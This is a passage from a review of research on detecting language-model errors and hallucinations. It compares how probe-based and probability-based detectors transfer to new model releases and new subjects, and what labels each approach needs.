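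Upgrades often move to a stronger model, and CHORD did slightly worse in that direction. It scored 0.77 when trained on small models and tested on large ones, and 0.79 the other way round, although the groups also differed in which model families they contained. On unseen benchmarks with the model held fixed, it scored 0.78. The researchers didn't test CHORD on a new model and a new benchmark at the same time, the combination on which GURI failed.

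### Adapting with a few labels

A detector can perform much worse on a new subject even when the model stays the same. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026), detectors based on individual neurons had an average AUROC of 0.78 in the subject they were trained on and 0.56 in others. A company that adopts a new release for a new purpose faces this problem in addition to the change of model.

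Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection*, show that a few labels can help a detector work on a new subject. They treated each of six question sets in turn as the new subject, with only 25 labelled questions. Their method trains a small probe on those and combines it with five older probes, one for each of the other sets. It weights each probe by how well it predicts errors on labelled questions held out from training. Across several open models, this raised AUROC by 6.8% compared with using the 25 questions alone. The benefit shrank with more labelled questions.

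The twenty-five questions required grading 375 answers, because the researchers put each question to the model in three wordings and drew five answers to each wording. A program graded the answers against known correct ones, but a company without an answer key would need another way to check them.

The method also doesn't remove the need to retrain when the model changes, because all six probes use the activations of one model. After an upgrade, the developer would have to rebuild the five older probes on the new release before combining them with the small one. That could still take little work, since public question sets come with answers and a program can do the grading. Only the 25 questions in the company's own field would need careful labelling.

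### What each approach needs from a new release

The table compares what a developer needs in order to train or adapt each kind of detector for a new release.

| Approach | Access to the new model | Labels on the new model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| MIND | Activations | Automatic, from Wikipedia |
| New probe trained on old labelled answers | Activations | None |
| Another model with a probe reads the answers | Text only | None |
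| CHORD | Activations | None, but needs labelled answers from several other models |
| GURI, moved unchanged | Ten likeliest tokens at each step, with probabilities | None, if the questions are of the same kind |
| LOS-Net with further training | Token probabilities | A labelled training set |
| Combined probes of Li and colleagues | Activations | 25 questions in the new subject, plus training sets in others |

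"None" applies only to training. With any of these methods, the developer still has to grade some of the new model's answers to check that the detector works. The developer also needs those grades to choose a threshold, because the error rate will have changed.

The labels used to train a detector also have to score "I don't know" as the user would. Deng and colleagues count it as truthful, while the string matching used by Goldshtein and colleagues normally counts it as an error. If a new release declines to answer more often than the old one, a detector trained on string-matching labels may learn to flag those honest replies as errors.

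None of these studies tests a detector on successive releases of one commercial family, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini. The probability experiments included only one closed model, GPT-4.1, and did not compare it with any other GPT release. Deng and colleagues included both Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, but their main experiment excluded the whole Qwen family from training when testing on a Qwen model. Obeso and colleagues had Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 read each other's replies, but one had 8 billion parameters and the other 70 billion, so any difference could come from size as well as version.

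A probe could transfer quite differently between one company's successive releases than between rival companies' models. It may keep working if the company trained the old model further, as in the checkpoint experiments. If the company trained a new model from scratch, the near-chance results between Llama, Qwen and Ministral are a better guide. Companies seldom say which they have done, and outsiders can't run a probe on a closed model to find out.
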